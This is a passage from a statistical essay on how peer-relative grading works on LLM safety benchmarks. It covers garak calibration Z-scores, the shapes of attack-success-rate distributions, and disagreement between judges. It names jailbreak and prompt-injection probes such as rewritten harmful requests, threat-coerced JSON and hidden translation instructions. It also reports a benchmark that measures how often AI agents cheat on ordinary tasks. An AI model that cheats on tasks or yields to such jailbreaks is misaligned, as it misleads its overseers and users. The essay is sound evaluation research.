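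To spot a regression, meaning a new version that is less safe than the last, a developer can compare the two versions directly, without a reference set or an outside standard. Cisco (2026) suggests making deployment conditional on a check for regressions in the most important types of attack and content, and a manual review whenever a model's results under different test regimes differ by more than 15 percentage points. The reliability of such checks depends heavily on the number of prompts. If a model's pass rate falls from 0.95 to 0.90 on two independent sets of 100 prompts, the drop is only about 1.3 standard errors and could easily be luck. With 1,000 prompts in each set, the same drop is more than four standard errors.

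## What shape the scores take

Whether a model passes a fixed limit doesn't depend on how other models score. The percentages behind a Z-score, a fitted curve or a robust threshold depend on how scores are distributed across models, and testers can check the distribution they assume against published results.

### Twenty-three models in garak's calibration file

garak's May 2025 calibration file summarises the pass rates of 23 models. The pull request that completed the file (a proposed change to the code) gives the full figures for 24 probe-detector pairs. Nearly all are pairs that the developers had just added or recalculated, so they are not a random sample of garak's tests.

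At the usual cutoff of 0.05, the Shapiro-Wilk test rejects a normal distribution for 11 of the 24 pairs but not for 12. In the remaining pair, every model scored 1.00, so there is no spread to test. If all 23 testable pairs came from normal populations, about one would fail by chance. Eight still fail at a cutoff of 0.0022, which corrects for running 23 tests.

The 12 pairs that pass have means between 0.31 and 0.83, where models have room to differ in both directions. Among the 11 that fail are all three pairs with a mean above 0.95 and any spread at all. Three pairs illustrate the range:

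| Probe | Mean | Standard deviation | p-value | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dan.DanInTheWild | 0.384 | 0.203 | 0.95 | Compatible with a bell curve |
| latentinjection.LatentJailbreak | 0.969 | 0.068 | 0.0000001 | Piled up near 1, with a lower tail |
| goodside.ThreatenJSON | 0.362 | 0.471 | 0.000002 | Two clumps, at 0 and 1 |

DanInTheWild is the closest of all 24 to a bell curve, but the match cannot be exact, because the fitted curve would put 3% of models below a pass rate of zero.

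LatentJailbreak shows a ceiling effect. The file does not list individual scores, but the summary figures limit their range. The failure rates average 0.031 and their squares average 0.0055. The average square cannot exceed the average rate times the highest rate, so the worst model failed at least 18% of the time. The square of its rate cannot exceed the sum of the squares for all 23 models, so it failed at most 36% of the time. Its score is therefore at least 2.2 standard deviations below the mean, while a perfect score is less than half a standard deviation above it.

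A p-value can be tiny even when the models differ very little. The smallest of the 24, about one in a billion, belongs to goodside.Tag, which has a mean of 0.998. Its figures are consistent with 23 models giving 96 answers each, where 21 models passed every time, one failed once and one failed four times. Those scores clearly don't form a bell curve, but the differences between the models are trivial.

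### Two clumps recovered from two numbers

ThreatenJSON's standard deviation is close to the largest that its mean allows. If a score x lies between 0 and 1, then x² is at most x, so the average of the squared scores is at most the mean, m. The variance equals the average of the squares minus m², which gives:

variance ≤ m − m² = m(1 − m)

If scores range from 0 to 1 and have mean m, their standard deviation is at most √(m(1 − m)), a limit known as the Bhatia-Davis inequality. A set of scores reaches this limit only if every score is 0 or 1.

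For ThreatenJSON, the limit on the standard deviation is √(0.362 × 0.638) = 0.481, and the actual standard deviation is 98% of that. Scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 would reach 58% of their limit, so a much higher percentage suggests that scores cluster near both 0 and 1. Three other pairs exceed 58%, one of them at 94%. None of the 12 pairs that pass the normality test exceeds 53%.

If each of the 23 models gave three answers, the number in garak's configuration for a single prompt, the two summary figures fit only one set of scores. Let a, b and c be the numbers of models that passed once, twice and three times. A mean of 0.36232 over 69 answers means 25 passes in total:

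a + 2b + 3c = 25

The squared pass rates average 0.47051² + 0.36232² = 0.35266. Multiplying by 23 models, and by nine to turn thirds into whole passes, gives 73:

a + 4b + 9c = 73

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives b = 24 − 3c, and substituting that into the first gives a = 3c − 23. Neither number can be negative, so c must be 8. Then a is 1 and b is 0, which leaves 14 models that never passed. (The totals come out as whole numbers only if garak divides by 23 when it calculates the variance. The calculation for the ten invented models divided by one less than the number of models.)

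So 14 models scored 0, one scored 1/3 and eight scored 1. Only one model scored close to the mean of 0.36. A version of the file dated five days earlier fits the same pattern, with 22 models and seven perfect scores, so the model the developers added in between evidently passed all three times.

### What a test can detect with 23 scores

The Shapiro-Wilk test is good at detecting extreme skew and isolated clumps, but with 23 scores it often misses milder departures from normality. If models' pass rates were spread evenly between two limits, the test would reject normality in only about a quarter of samples of this size. The 12 pairs that pass may therefore include some that would fail with 100 models.

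Failing a normality test doesn't identify the shape of the scores either. LatentJailbreak and ThreatenJSON both fail overwhelmingly, but LatentJailbreak's scores form a single clump near the top, while ThreatenJSON's form two clumps at opposite ends. Converting to log-odds might bring LatentJailbreak's scores closer to a bell curve, but no rescaling can do this for ThreatenJSON's.

The dip test, which the statisticians J. A. and P. M. Hartigan introduced in 1985, tests whether scores have more than one peak. It calculates the share of scores at or below each value, then finds the single-peaked distribution that matches those shares most closely. The dip is the largest remaining gap between the two. To judge its size, the tester compares it with the dips in samples from a uniform distribution, which has no second peak, though a small sample from it can easily appear to have one.

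The dip for ThreatenJSON is 0.17. Eight of the 23 models score exactly 1, and a smooth curve with its only peak at 0 must miss that jump of 8/23 by at least half. With 23 scores, a dip of about 0.10 is enough to reject a single clump at the 5% level, so the evidence for two clumps is strong. But ThreatenJSON is a special case, because the dip test needs individual scores and garak's file gives only summaries. Publishing the 23 pass rates for each pair would add little to the file's size and would let users run the test themselves.

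### Published results for larger groups of models

garak's pairs each cover one narrow kind of failure. Most published benchmarks instead give each model an overall attack-success rate (ASR) across many attacks.

*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on harmful requests, first in their original form and then rewritten by software in literary or scholarly styles. The average attack success rate was 3.84% for the original requests and 55.75% for the rewritten ones. With an average of 3.84%, most models must have scored close to zero on the original requests, and no more than five could have exceeded 20%. On the rewritten requests, the same models ranged from 9.2% to 81.0%.

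*PANDAGUARD* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 49 models against about 20 attacks for its benchmark, PandaBench. Without added defences, the models' overall attack success rates (ASRs) ranged from 0.3% to 38.8%. In Cisco's multi-turn tests, where the attacker can adapt over several messages, the ASRs of 15 closed commercial models ranged from 7.9% to 88.3%.

This table counts the models in each ten-point band:

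| ASR | Adversarial Humanities, rewritten | PandaBench, no defence | Cisco, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 1 | 26 | 1 |
| 10–20% | 1 | 15 | 7 |
| 20–30% | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 30–40% | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 40–50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 50–60% | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 60–70% | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 70–80% | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 80–90% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of models | 31 | 49 | 15 |
| Mean | 55.8% | 12.0% | 27.5% |
| Median | 63.6% | 9.8% | 16.2% |
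| Standard deviation (points) | 21.3 | 8.5 | 23.8 |
| Shapiro-Wilk p-value | 0.002 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

None of the three sets of scores looks like a bell curve, and their shapes differ. PandaBench has one clump of fairly safe models and a long tail of less safe ones. This shape is the easiest to handle because converting the scores to log-odds removes most of the skew. The fifth-lowest ASR is 6 points below the median and the fifth-highest is 15 points above it, but on the log-odds scale the distances are 1.0 and 1.1.

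The rewritten requests produce the opposite skew, with most models failing more than half the time and a smaller group doing much better. The eighth-lowest ASR is 27 percentage points below the median, and the eighth-highest is 10 points above it. Converting to log-odds hardly reduces the skew, since the distances become 1.1 and 0.4.

A single cluster with a long tail of safer models fits the 31 scores well enough. Ten models score between 9.2% and 41.1%, 21 score between 54.2% and 81.0%, and the 13-point gap between these groups is nearly twice as wide as any other. But the dip statistic is only about 0.05, and with 31 models it would need to be roughly 0.08 to reject a single cluster. Splitting a sample at its widest gap will make almost any data look like two groups, so the evidence for a real split in this benchmark is suggestive at best.

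Cisco sorts the 15 models it tested into three bands. Eight models have multi-turn attack success rates (ASRs) of 16.2% or less, and five fall between 23.5% and 43.5%. The remaining two, Gemini 3 Pro at 73.4% and Grok 4.1 Fast at 88.3%, are too few to call a clump. The same models form a different pattern when the attacker can send only one message. At least seven then have ASRs below 5%, while two of Amazon's Nova models reach about 64%. A third, Nova 2 Lite, has a single-turn ASR of 34%, although its multi-turn ASR is the lowest in the group. The shape of the scores therefore depends on both the models and the test, so a tester cannot assume that another test will produce the same shape.

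Scores vary just as much in smaller and less detailed sources. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports overall ASRs from 44.3% to 81.6% for nine models that use outside tools. Those nine rates pass the Shapiro-Wilk test (p ≈ 0.3), but samples this small rarely fail it. One of the 25 attacks succeeded against every model because it acts where the models cannot observe it. Its success rates therefore have no spread and cannot separate safer models from weaker ones.

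TELUS Digital's *620,000 AI attacks*, a summary from a company that sells AI testing, reports attack success rates from 1.3% to nearly 93% across 34 models. Ten models were below 5%, while most of those popular in commercial products were above 40%. That would be a very wide distribution with a cluster near zero, but the summary gives too few figures to tell whether there is a second cluster.

Results for refusals of harmful biology questions are similar. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that in one test, 40% of models refused more than 80% of the prompts, 35% refused fewer than half, and only a quarter fell in between. In a second biology test, 15% of models refused more than 80% of the prompts, 35% refused fewer than 20%, and half fell in between.

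The newest data come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the testing company launched in December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. This is not an attack-success rate, but it is also a proportion for which lower is better, and it covers 20 models. Each model's rate is the average over 25 scenarios, and Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. These are some of the results:

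| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The figures for the two Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The seven lowest of the 20 rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, and none is above 8.0%. More than a third of the rates are therefore close to zero, while the highest are above 50%. In Gray Swan's tests of 54 models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, the newest models all have rates close to zero. The safeguards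 of GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon fail on 1.4% to 6.2% of single attempts.

### Few prompts and all-or-nothing behaviour

Scores on a test with few prompts can clump because models tend to give the same result each time they see a prompt. ThreatenJSON has a single prompt and allows only four scores (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1), but the limited set of scores doesn't alone explain the clumping. If every model had the same 36% chance of passing on each of three tries, about six of the 23 would never pass, ten would pass once, six twice and one three times. The actual numbers were 14, one, none and eight. Nearly every model always passed or always failed, and there were no other prompts to average this out.

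More prompts would help if models behaved independently on each one. Suppose all models were equally safe overall, but each always passed some prompts and always failed others. The standard deviation of their scores would shrink from 0.47 with one prompt to about 0.09 with 25. Adding prompts that share a template helps much less, and repeating a prompt may add almost nothing. Birhan and colleagues ran five scenarios three times for each attack, at a setting that makes a model's answers as predictable as possible, so their 15 trials probably contain little more information than five would.

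Averaging over different attacks has a similar smoothing effect, which partly explains why overall scores look less irregular than the scores for garak's individual pairs. In PandaBench, results for the most successful attack form roughly two clumps, even after Shen and colleagues average them over nine defences and the undefended case. The attack's ASR is 5% or less for 12 of the 49 models, 25% or more for 28, and in between for the other nine. The overall scores don't show these clumps. A sigma flag is therefore applied to differently shaped data depending on whether it covers a single attack or a whole benchmark, even when the models are the same.

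### Developers train their models differently

Another likely cause is that developers put different amounts of effort into resisting attacks. The rewritten requests in the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark show this clearly when the results are grouped by developer:

| Developer | ASR on rewritten requests |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 9.2%; Claude Opus 4.6: 15.6%; Claude Haiku 4.5: 25.5% |
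| MiniMax | M2.7: 29.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Mini: 22.5%; GPT-5.4: 30.2%; GPT-OSS 120B: 55.6%; GPT-OSS 20B: 59.5% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 3.5 27B: 29.3%; 3.5 Flash: 37.0%; 3.5 Plus: 38.6%; 3.6 Plus: 41.1%; 3 Max Thinking: 63.8% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout: 61.5%; Llama 4 Maverick: 63.6% |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast: 54.2%; Grok 4.20: 77.2% |
| ByteDance | Seed 2.0 Lite: 62.5%; Seed 1.6: 66.4%; Seed 2.0 Mini: 72.0% |
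| Mistral AI | Small 2603: 65.2%; Large 2512: 79.8% |
| DeepSeek | R1 0528: 72.6%; V3.2: 74.5% |
| Z.ai | GLM 5.1: 72.3%; GLM 5 Turbo: 75.3% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5: 74.1% |
| Google | Gemma 4 31B: 68.4%; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 73.2%; Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: 77.5%; Gemini 3 Flash: 81.0% |

Differences between developers account for 83% of the variance in these rates. Grouping the 31 models at random, with the same group sizes, would account for 37% on average. All ten of the safer models come from four developers, but two of those, OpenAI and Alibaba, also have models among the other 21. OpenAI's two weaker models are the ones with open weights, and Alibaba's one weaker model is from an older generation than its other four. The release and the training recipe seem to matter as well as the developer.

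One model family can also create a tail. In PandaBench, only eight of the 49 models have an overall ASR above 20%. These are Grok-2 and all seven Qwen3 models tested, which range from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Alibaba's older Qwen2.5 models all score below 18%. Without Qwen3, the tail would be much shorter, and a reference set with one model from each developer would probably have missed most of the tail.

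*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports a sharp split among frontier models in July 2026. Under identical conditions, the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, whereas attackers could break those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. Four models are too few to establish a distribution, but the result is consistent with some developers having installed a particular set of defences and others not.

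Scores also vary with model size. Models with 10 billion parameters or fewer failed 86% of the time in TELUS Digital's tests, far more often than large ones. This pattern doesn't always hold. In PandaBench, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 has an ASR of 4.5%, while the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 has one of 26.1%. A model's settings can also change its score. Turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode cut its multi-turn ASR in Cisco's tests from 88.3% to 43.5%. Cisco counts the two modes as separate models, and a reference set that included only one of them would have a noticeably different upper tail.

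### The judge can change the shape

All of these distributions also depend partly on the method used to decide whether an attack has succeeded. For example, every model in garak's bag got a perfect score on the dan.AutoDANCached jailbreak prompts from a detector that looks for signs that the model has adopted the jailbreak's persona. A second detector, which looks for signs of refusal, gives the same answers a mean pass rate of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.29. A tester who used only the first detector would conclude that the models do not differ.

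The two detectors also give different results on a related probe, dan.Ablation_Dan_11_0, but this time the means are nearly equal, at 0.41 and 0.39, and the difference is in the spread. The standard deviations are 0.46 and 0.33, or 94% and 68% of the Bhatia-Davis limit. Under the first detector, almost all models either always pass or always fail, while under the second, more of them fall in between.

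The effect is larger for the translation attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested, as the results for each model show:

| Scorer | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Qwen3 | Combined ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absence of refusal phrases | 92% | 100% | 96% | 96.0% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 50% | 80% | 58% | 62.7% |
| Language model with written criteria | 2% | 6% | 0% | 2.7% |

The first scorer puts all three models near the top of the scale, and the third puts them near the bottom. The second spreads them over 30 points, compared with 8 and 6 for the other two. This wider range doesn't make it more accurate, since many of the answers it counts as harmful probably just translate the request back into English. The pattern reverses for another attack in the same study, where the classifier scores all three models at 0% and the language model scores them between 30% and 50%.

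Judges often disagree, even when they are all capable language models with identical instructions. Shen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Three language-model judges had kappas between 0.41 and 0.45 with each other, while a simple check for refusal phrases had kappas of about 0.1 with each of them. Scoring rules also differ between benchmarks. PandaBench counts an attack as successful only if the judge gives the answer the maximum score of 10, which pushes ASRs towards zero. Galisai and colleagues told their judges to classify doubtful answers as unsafe, which pushes ASRs up. These rules may partly explain why ASRs are mostly near zero on PandaBench and mostly above 50% on Galisai and colleagues' benchmark.

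An inaccurate judge can make scores look more normal than they are. With an accurate judge, perfectly safe models would all score zero. The judge in MLCommons' first jailbreak benchmark, however, wrongly marked 29.7% of safe answers as violations. If it made this error at the same rate for every model, sampling error would spread the safe models' scores in a narrow bell shape around 30%, and they would probably pass a Shapiro-Wilk test.

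## What limits, skew and clumps do to a flag

Pass rates cannot go below 0 or above 1, so Z-scores have limits too. If the reference mean is m and the standard deviation is s, a model that fails every attempt and a model that resists every attempt get:

worst possible Z = (0 − m)/s = −m/s

best possible Z = (1 − m)/s

Both limits depend only on the reference models' results, so a tester can calculate them before testing a candidate. These are the limits for some of the pairs in garak's May 2025 calibration file:

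| Probe | Mean | Standard deviation | Worst possible Z | Best possible Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goodside.ThreatenJSON | 0.362 | 0.471 | −0.77 | +1.36 |
| dan.Ablation_Dan_11_0, persona detector | 0.405 | 0.464 | −0.87 | +1.28 |
| latentinjection.LatentInjectionTranslationEnFr | 0.231 | 0.211 | −1.09 | +3.65 |
| dan.DanInTheWild | 0.384 | 0.203 | −1.89 | +3.03 |
| dan.AutoDANCached, refusal detector | 0.671 | 0.288 | −2.33 | +1.14 |
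| ansiescape.AnsiRaw | 0.833 | 0.089 | −9.33 | +1.87 |
| latentinjection.LatentJailbreak | 0.969 | 0.068 | −14.3 | +0.46 |

A model that fails every time on ThreatenJSON gets a Z-score of −0.77, so no model can score below −1, which garak labels "much worse than average". The same is true whenever the standard deviation is larger than the mean, as it is for the persona detector in the second row and for a third pair in the file, av_spam_scanning.EICAR, where the worst possible Z-score is −0.92.

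A stricter threshold is unreachable far more often. Of the 23 pairs with full published figures and some spread, 11 have a worst possible Z-score above −2, so AdversaryPilot's rule for a critical finding could never apply to them. One of the 11 is DanInTheWild, whose scores are closer to a bell curve than those of any other pair. A roughly normal shape therefore doesn't guarantee that a sigma flag can work, because the mean also has to be far enough from zero.

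When the mean is near the top of the scale, models cannot get the high grades. On LatentJailbreak, a perfect model gets a Z-score of only +0.46, so no model can be "much better than average", while a model that resists 90% of the attacks gets −1.02. The two other pairs with means above 0.95 also have a best possible Z-score below +1.

The limits cannot both be close to zero. The product of their sizes is m(1 − m)/s², which is at least 1 because s² is at most m(1 − m) by the Bhatia-Davis inequality. If a clumped or skewed set of scores makes one end of the grading scale unreachable, the other end must be reachable. For ThreatenJSON the product is 1.04, almost the minimum.

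### The same grade for very different pass rates

With grade boundaries at −1, −0.125, 0.125 and 1, these pass rates earn each relative grade:

| Relative grade | ThreatenJSON | LatentJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | below 0.901 |
| 2 | below 0.304 | 0.901 to 0.961 |
| 3 | 0.304 to 0.421 | 0.961 to 0.977 |
| 4 | 0.421 to 0.833 | above 0.977 |
| 5 | above 0.833 | none |

A model that resists 45% of the attempts on ThreatenJSON gets a 4, while one that resists 95% on LatentJailbreak gets a 2. LatentJailbreak is much easier for most models, so defenders of Z-scores can fairly say that an adjustment for difficulty should move the grade boundaries this way. But the difference in difficulty doesn't explain why the lowest grade available on ThreatenJSON is a 2, and a developer who gets a 2 can't tell from the grade that it is the lowest.

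Skew also makes the grades uneven. On LatentJailbreak, grades 2 to 4 cover the top tenth of the scale and grade 1 covers the rest. A model that fails 10% of the time and one that fails 100% of the time both get a 1, although their Z-scores are far apart (−1.02 and −14.3). On an easy test, it therefore helps to read the Z-score or the pass rate alongside garak's grade.

### Two clumps

The 23 ThreatenJSON scores that can be reconstructed from the mean and standard deviation fall into the five grades like this:

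| Relative grade | Models expected from a normal curve | Actual models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 14 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 1 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 8 |

The 14 models that always failed are all at −0.77, and the eight that always passed are all at +1.36. This distribution is very unlike a bell curve, yet 15 of the 23 models (65%) lie between −1 and +1, which agrees with the documentation's statement that roughly two-thirds of models do. That percentage is therefore a poor check on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve.

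The −0.77 follows almost entirely from the number of models in each clump. Suppose a share w of the models all have the same low score, a, and the rest all have the same high score, b. The mean is then (1 − w)(b − a) above the low score, and the standard deviation is (b − a)√(w(1 − w)). Dividing one by the other gives:

Z-score of the weak models = −√((1 − w)/w)

The scores a and b have cancelled out. Weak models at 0.00 and strong ones at 1.00 get the same Z-scores as weak models at 0.70 and strong ones at 0.90. Only the share of weak models matters:

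| Weak models out of 23 | Z-score of each weak model |
|---|---|
| 1 | −4.69 |
| 2 | −3.24 |
| 4 | −2.18 |
| 5 | −1.90 |
| 11 | −1.04 |
| 12 | −0.96 |

A threshold of −2 flags the weak models if there are four, but not if there are five. A threshold of −1 flags them until they are in the majority. This masking is caused by a whole group instead of one extreme model. It is the most serious problem clumps cause, because a weakness becomes harder to flag as more developers share it. A candidate that scores like the weak models also gets their Z-score, so the tester's choice of reference models can determine whether it is flagged.

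Scores within a real clump vary, which changes the numbers slightly. The formula gives −0.80 for 14 weak models out of 23, but the actual figure is −0.77 because one ThreatenJSON model scored between the two clumps.

### A bound for any shape

Cantelli's inequality limits how many models can lie below a threshold, even when nothing is known about the shape of the score distribution. At most 1/(1 + k²) of any population lies k or more standard deviations below its mean.

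To prove the bound, let D be the number of standard deviations by which a model falls below the mean, so that D averages 0 and D² averages 1 across all models. For any positive number u, the average of (D + u)² is then 1 + u². Every model with D of at least k has a (D + u)² of at least (k + u)², so the share of such models is at most (1 + u²)/(k + u)². This limit is smallest when u = 1/k, where it equals 1/(1 + k²).

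If the scores have a single peak, a sharper result applies, a one-sided form of the Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality. The table compares both bounds with the normal curve and with four of the sets of scores already described:

| | More than 1 standard deviation worse than the mean | More than 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal curve | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Most possible with a single peak | 33.3% | 8.9% |
| Most possible with any shape | 50% | 20% |
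| ThreatenJSON, 23 models | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, rewritten requests, 31 models | 13% | 0% |
| Cisco's multi-turn tests, 15 models | 13% | 7% |
| PandaBench, 49 models | at most 16% | at least 6% |

A flag that a tester expects to catch one model in 44 could catch as many as one in five. This happens when the scores form two tight clumps and the weaker clump holds a fifth of the models, which is a plausible pattern.

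A normal curve predicts the share of models below −1 better than the share below −2. In the three benchmarks with skewed scores, the share below −1 is roughly what the curve predicts or a little less, while the share below −2 ranges from zero to about three times the prediction. No model in the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark falls below −2, because attacks on it would have to succeed more than 98% of the time. A long tail of weak models, as in PandaBench, puts more models below −2 than the curve predicts. If failure rates followed an exponential distribution, 13.5% of models would be more than one standard deviation worse than the mean and 5% more than two. It is therefore often tolerable to read garak's grade 1 as "roughly the worst sixth", although ThreatenJSON is an exception, but it is not safe to read a threshold of −2 as "the worst 2%".

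A cautious tester could use Cantelli's bound to set the threshold. A threshold of −2.38 would guarantee that no more than 15% of models, the share garak's developers call terrible, fall below it. Lowering that limit to 2.3% would take a threshold of about −6.6. A model could score that low on only four of the 23 pairs, so the flag would almost never go off.

### When every reference model agrees

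None of these formulas works when the standard deviation is zero. garak's calibration file has at least three such pairs, all with a mean of 1: AutoDANCached with the persona detector, realtoxicityprompts.RTPBlank, and xss.ColabAIDataLeakage.

Grades on these pairs depend on the minimum standard deviation, which garak's documentation does not give, but a published scan narrows the range. NVIDIA's *Viewing Audit Job Results*, a guide to a service that runs garak, includes a sample report from November 2025 in which a small Nemotron model gets a perfect score on the goodside.Tag probe and a Z-score of 0.1. The calibration file's mean of 0.9977 and standard deviation of 0.0087 would give a Z-score of 0.26. A Z-score that rounds to 0.1 requires a standard deviation between about 0.015 and 0.045. The scan used a calibration made one day after the published figures, so a recalculation could explain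 the difference, but the minimum is the more likely cause.

A minimum in that range makes the persona detector very strict. The reference figures for AutoDANCached's other detector are consistent with nine answers per model, or three prompts with three answers each. An ordinary scan collects five answers per prompt, so 15 in total. If one of the 15 fails, the pass rate is 0.933 and the Z-score is between −1.5 and −4.4, depending on the minimum. The relative grade is 1 across that whole range.

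Chance could easily produce that failure. A model with a 1% chance of failing each time has a 14% chance of at least one failure in 15 independent answers. The reference models may be no better. The 23 models gave nine answers each, and 207 passes in a row are compatible with an average failure rate of up to about 1.4%. The model with the worst grade may therefore have been unlucky rather than more likely to fail.

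A confidence interval would warn the user, but garak adds one only when a pair has at least 30 results, so the pairs where a single answer can decide the grade don't get one.

A larger minimum would allow one failure in 15. garak's developers could follow ISO's advice and set each probe's minimum according to what matters in practice.

### A perfect score labelled "elevated risk"

The Nemotron model also passed every attempt on AutoDANCached, as did all the reference models, so its Z-score is 0.0. NVIDIA's sample report describes the 100% pass rate as "minimal risk" and the Z-score of 0.0 as "elevated risk", and puts the top grade, 5, beside both.

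Two older samples from garak version 0.12.0 suggest how this happened. In NVIDIA's report from July 2025, the same model's Z-scores from AutoDANCached's two detectors both round to zero and are labeled "average". However, its relative grade is 3 on the detector where its pass rate is 66.7% and 5 on the one where its pass rate is 100%. A report NVIDIA generated for a DeepSeek model in August has the same grades and labels.

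The relative grade evidently depends on something besides the Z-score. Most likely, garak gives a 5 to any perfect pass rate but still chooses the label from the Z-score alone. A display error in the relative grade alone would not explain the result, because the combined grade, which is the lower of the absolute and relative grades, is also 5. By November the developers had apparently replaced the label "average" with "elevated risk". "Average" accurately describes a model that ties with all the others, but "elevated risk" is a false claim about its safety. The explanatory notes in the November report add to the confusion by calling the same middle band "competitive".

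An exception for perfect scores is sensible, since a model that cannot do better should not lose marks. It would also give a perfect model a 5 on LatentJailbreak, where the Z-score boundaries alone allow only a 4, and likewise in the invented reference set. But it can also make missing a single pass lower the grade sharply. On AutoDANCached's persona detector, a model with 15 passes gets a 5 and a model with 14 gets a 1.

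### Whether the lower of two grades solves the problem

The developers' main defence of the Z-score is that garak keeps the lower of the absolute and relative grades. This works well on hard tests. LatentInjectionTranslationEnFr hides instructions in a text that the model has to translate, and the reference models resist 23% of the time on average. A candidate that resists 45% of the time has a Z-score of +1.04 and a relative grade of 5, although most attacks succeed. NVIDIA's reports give a pass rate of 66.7% an absolute grade of 3, so the candidate's absolute grade, and therefore its combined grade, can be at most 3. On ThreatenJSON, a model that fails every attempt gets a relative grade of 2 and presumably an absolute grade of 1.

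garak's documentation on reporting undercuts this a little. It describes absolute scores as "only alarming or reassuring for very poor or very good Z-scores". A user who followed that advice would not be alarmed by a pass rate of zero on ThreatenJSON, where very poor Z-scores cannot occur. The proposal for garak's overall score also listed, as an open question, whether second-tier probes should use the relative grade when the absolute one is lower. That would have removed the protection for those probes, but the current documentation applies the lower grade to both tiers.

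The rule still cannot raise a low relative grade, so a model that resists 90% of LatentJailbreak attacks, with a relative grade of 1 and an absolute grade of at least 3, gets a combined grade of 1. The minimum standard deviation does not change this, because this pair's own standard deviation of 0.068 is already larger. The label "terrible" hardly fits this candidate, since at least one reference model did much worse, with a failure rate of 18% or more. Judging from the mean and standard deviation, between one and five of the 23 reference models could be below −1.

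Developers of a security tool may reasonably prefer false alarms to missed weaknesses if somebody reads the full report, but that choice is harder to defend when the grade feeds into a single overall score. The absolute grade usually determines the combined grade on hard tests, while the relative grade usually does on easy ones. Two models may therefore both fail with a combined grade of 1, even though one let nearly every attack through and the other let through one in ten when its peers let through one in thirty.

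### Four approaches to ThreatenJSON

ThreatenJSON is a hard case for all four approaches. Its prompt uses a threat to make the model answer only in JSON, a data format, and a model passes if it does not comply. The reference models gave three answers each, and an ordinary scan collects five. Here are three possible candidates, with 0, 3 and 5 passes out of 5:

| Method | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
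|---|---|---|---|
| Z-score | −0.77 | +0.51 | +1.36 |
| Z-score on the log-odds scale | −1.02 | +0.47 | +1.60 |
| Beta-binomial model: share of models expected to do no better | 60% | 64% | 100% |
| Robust Z-score from the median and MAD | undefined | infinite | infinite |
| Conformal p-value | 0.63 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Fixed limit: at most 10% of attacks succeed | fail | fail | pass |
| Ratio to a reference system that always fails | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
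| Ratio to a reference system that never fails | undefined | undefined | undefined |

The ordinary Z-score ranks the candidates correctly but doesn't work as a flag, because no result can score as low as −1. It also places the candidate with 3 passes half a standard deviation above the average, though almost none of the reference models score near that average.

With log-odds, the model with no passes falls just below −1 and gets flagged, but this result comes from the correction that adds one half to the passes and the failures. With three answers instead of five, a model that always fails would get −0.77 again, so asking it the same question twice more would be enough to give it the worst grade.

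The beta-binomial model describes the shape best. With α of about 0.025 and β of about 0.042, it puts more than 90% of models' true pass rates below 0.1 or above 0.9. But the fit depends heavily on the one reference model that passed once out of three times. If that model had failed all three, the best-fitting α and β would have shrunk towards zero, and the fitted distribution would have included only pass rates of exactly 0 or 1. A hierarchical model would do no better, because a single prompt isn't enough to distinguish a model that is weak in general from one that is weak against this prompt in particular.

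Robust statistics fail because more than half of the reference models scored 0, which makes both the MAD and Qn zero. Ranks still work, and they correctly show that a model that always fails is ordinary. But no candidate can get a p-value below 0.63, so ranks cannot produce a flag on this probe. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because a model that usually passes is less likely to have a perfect record over five answers than over three. The tester can fix that by collecting three answers from the candidate as well.

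Ratios depend on the reference system. If the reference were one of the 14 models that always failed, AILuminate's rules would grade a candidate that also always fails as Good, and one that fails 40% of the time as Very Good. If it were one of the eight that always passed, the ratio would be undefined, though a candidate with no failures would still earn an Excellent under the separate 0.1% limit on failures.

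Only the fixed limit clearly separates the candidate that always passes from the one that always fails without using the other models' scores. But there is too little evidence to apply it reliably. Five passes out of five are compatible with a true pass rate as low as 0.55 on this prompt, and they are no evidence about other threats. The tester also has to justify the 10%, which means deciding how much harm a model does by answering in JSON because somebody threatened it, and on most systems that is probably very little.

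## What a few dozen related models can support

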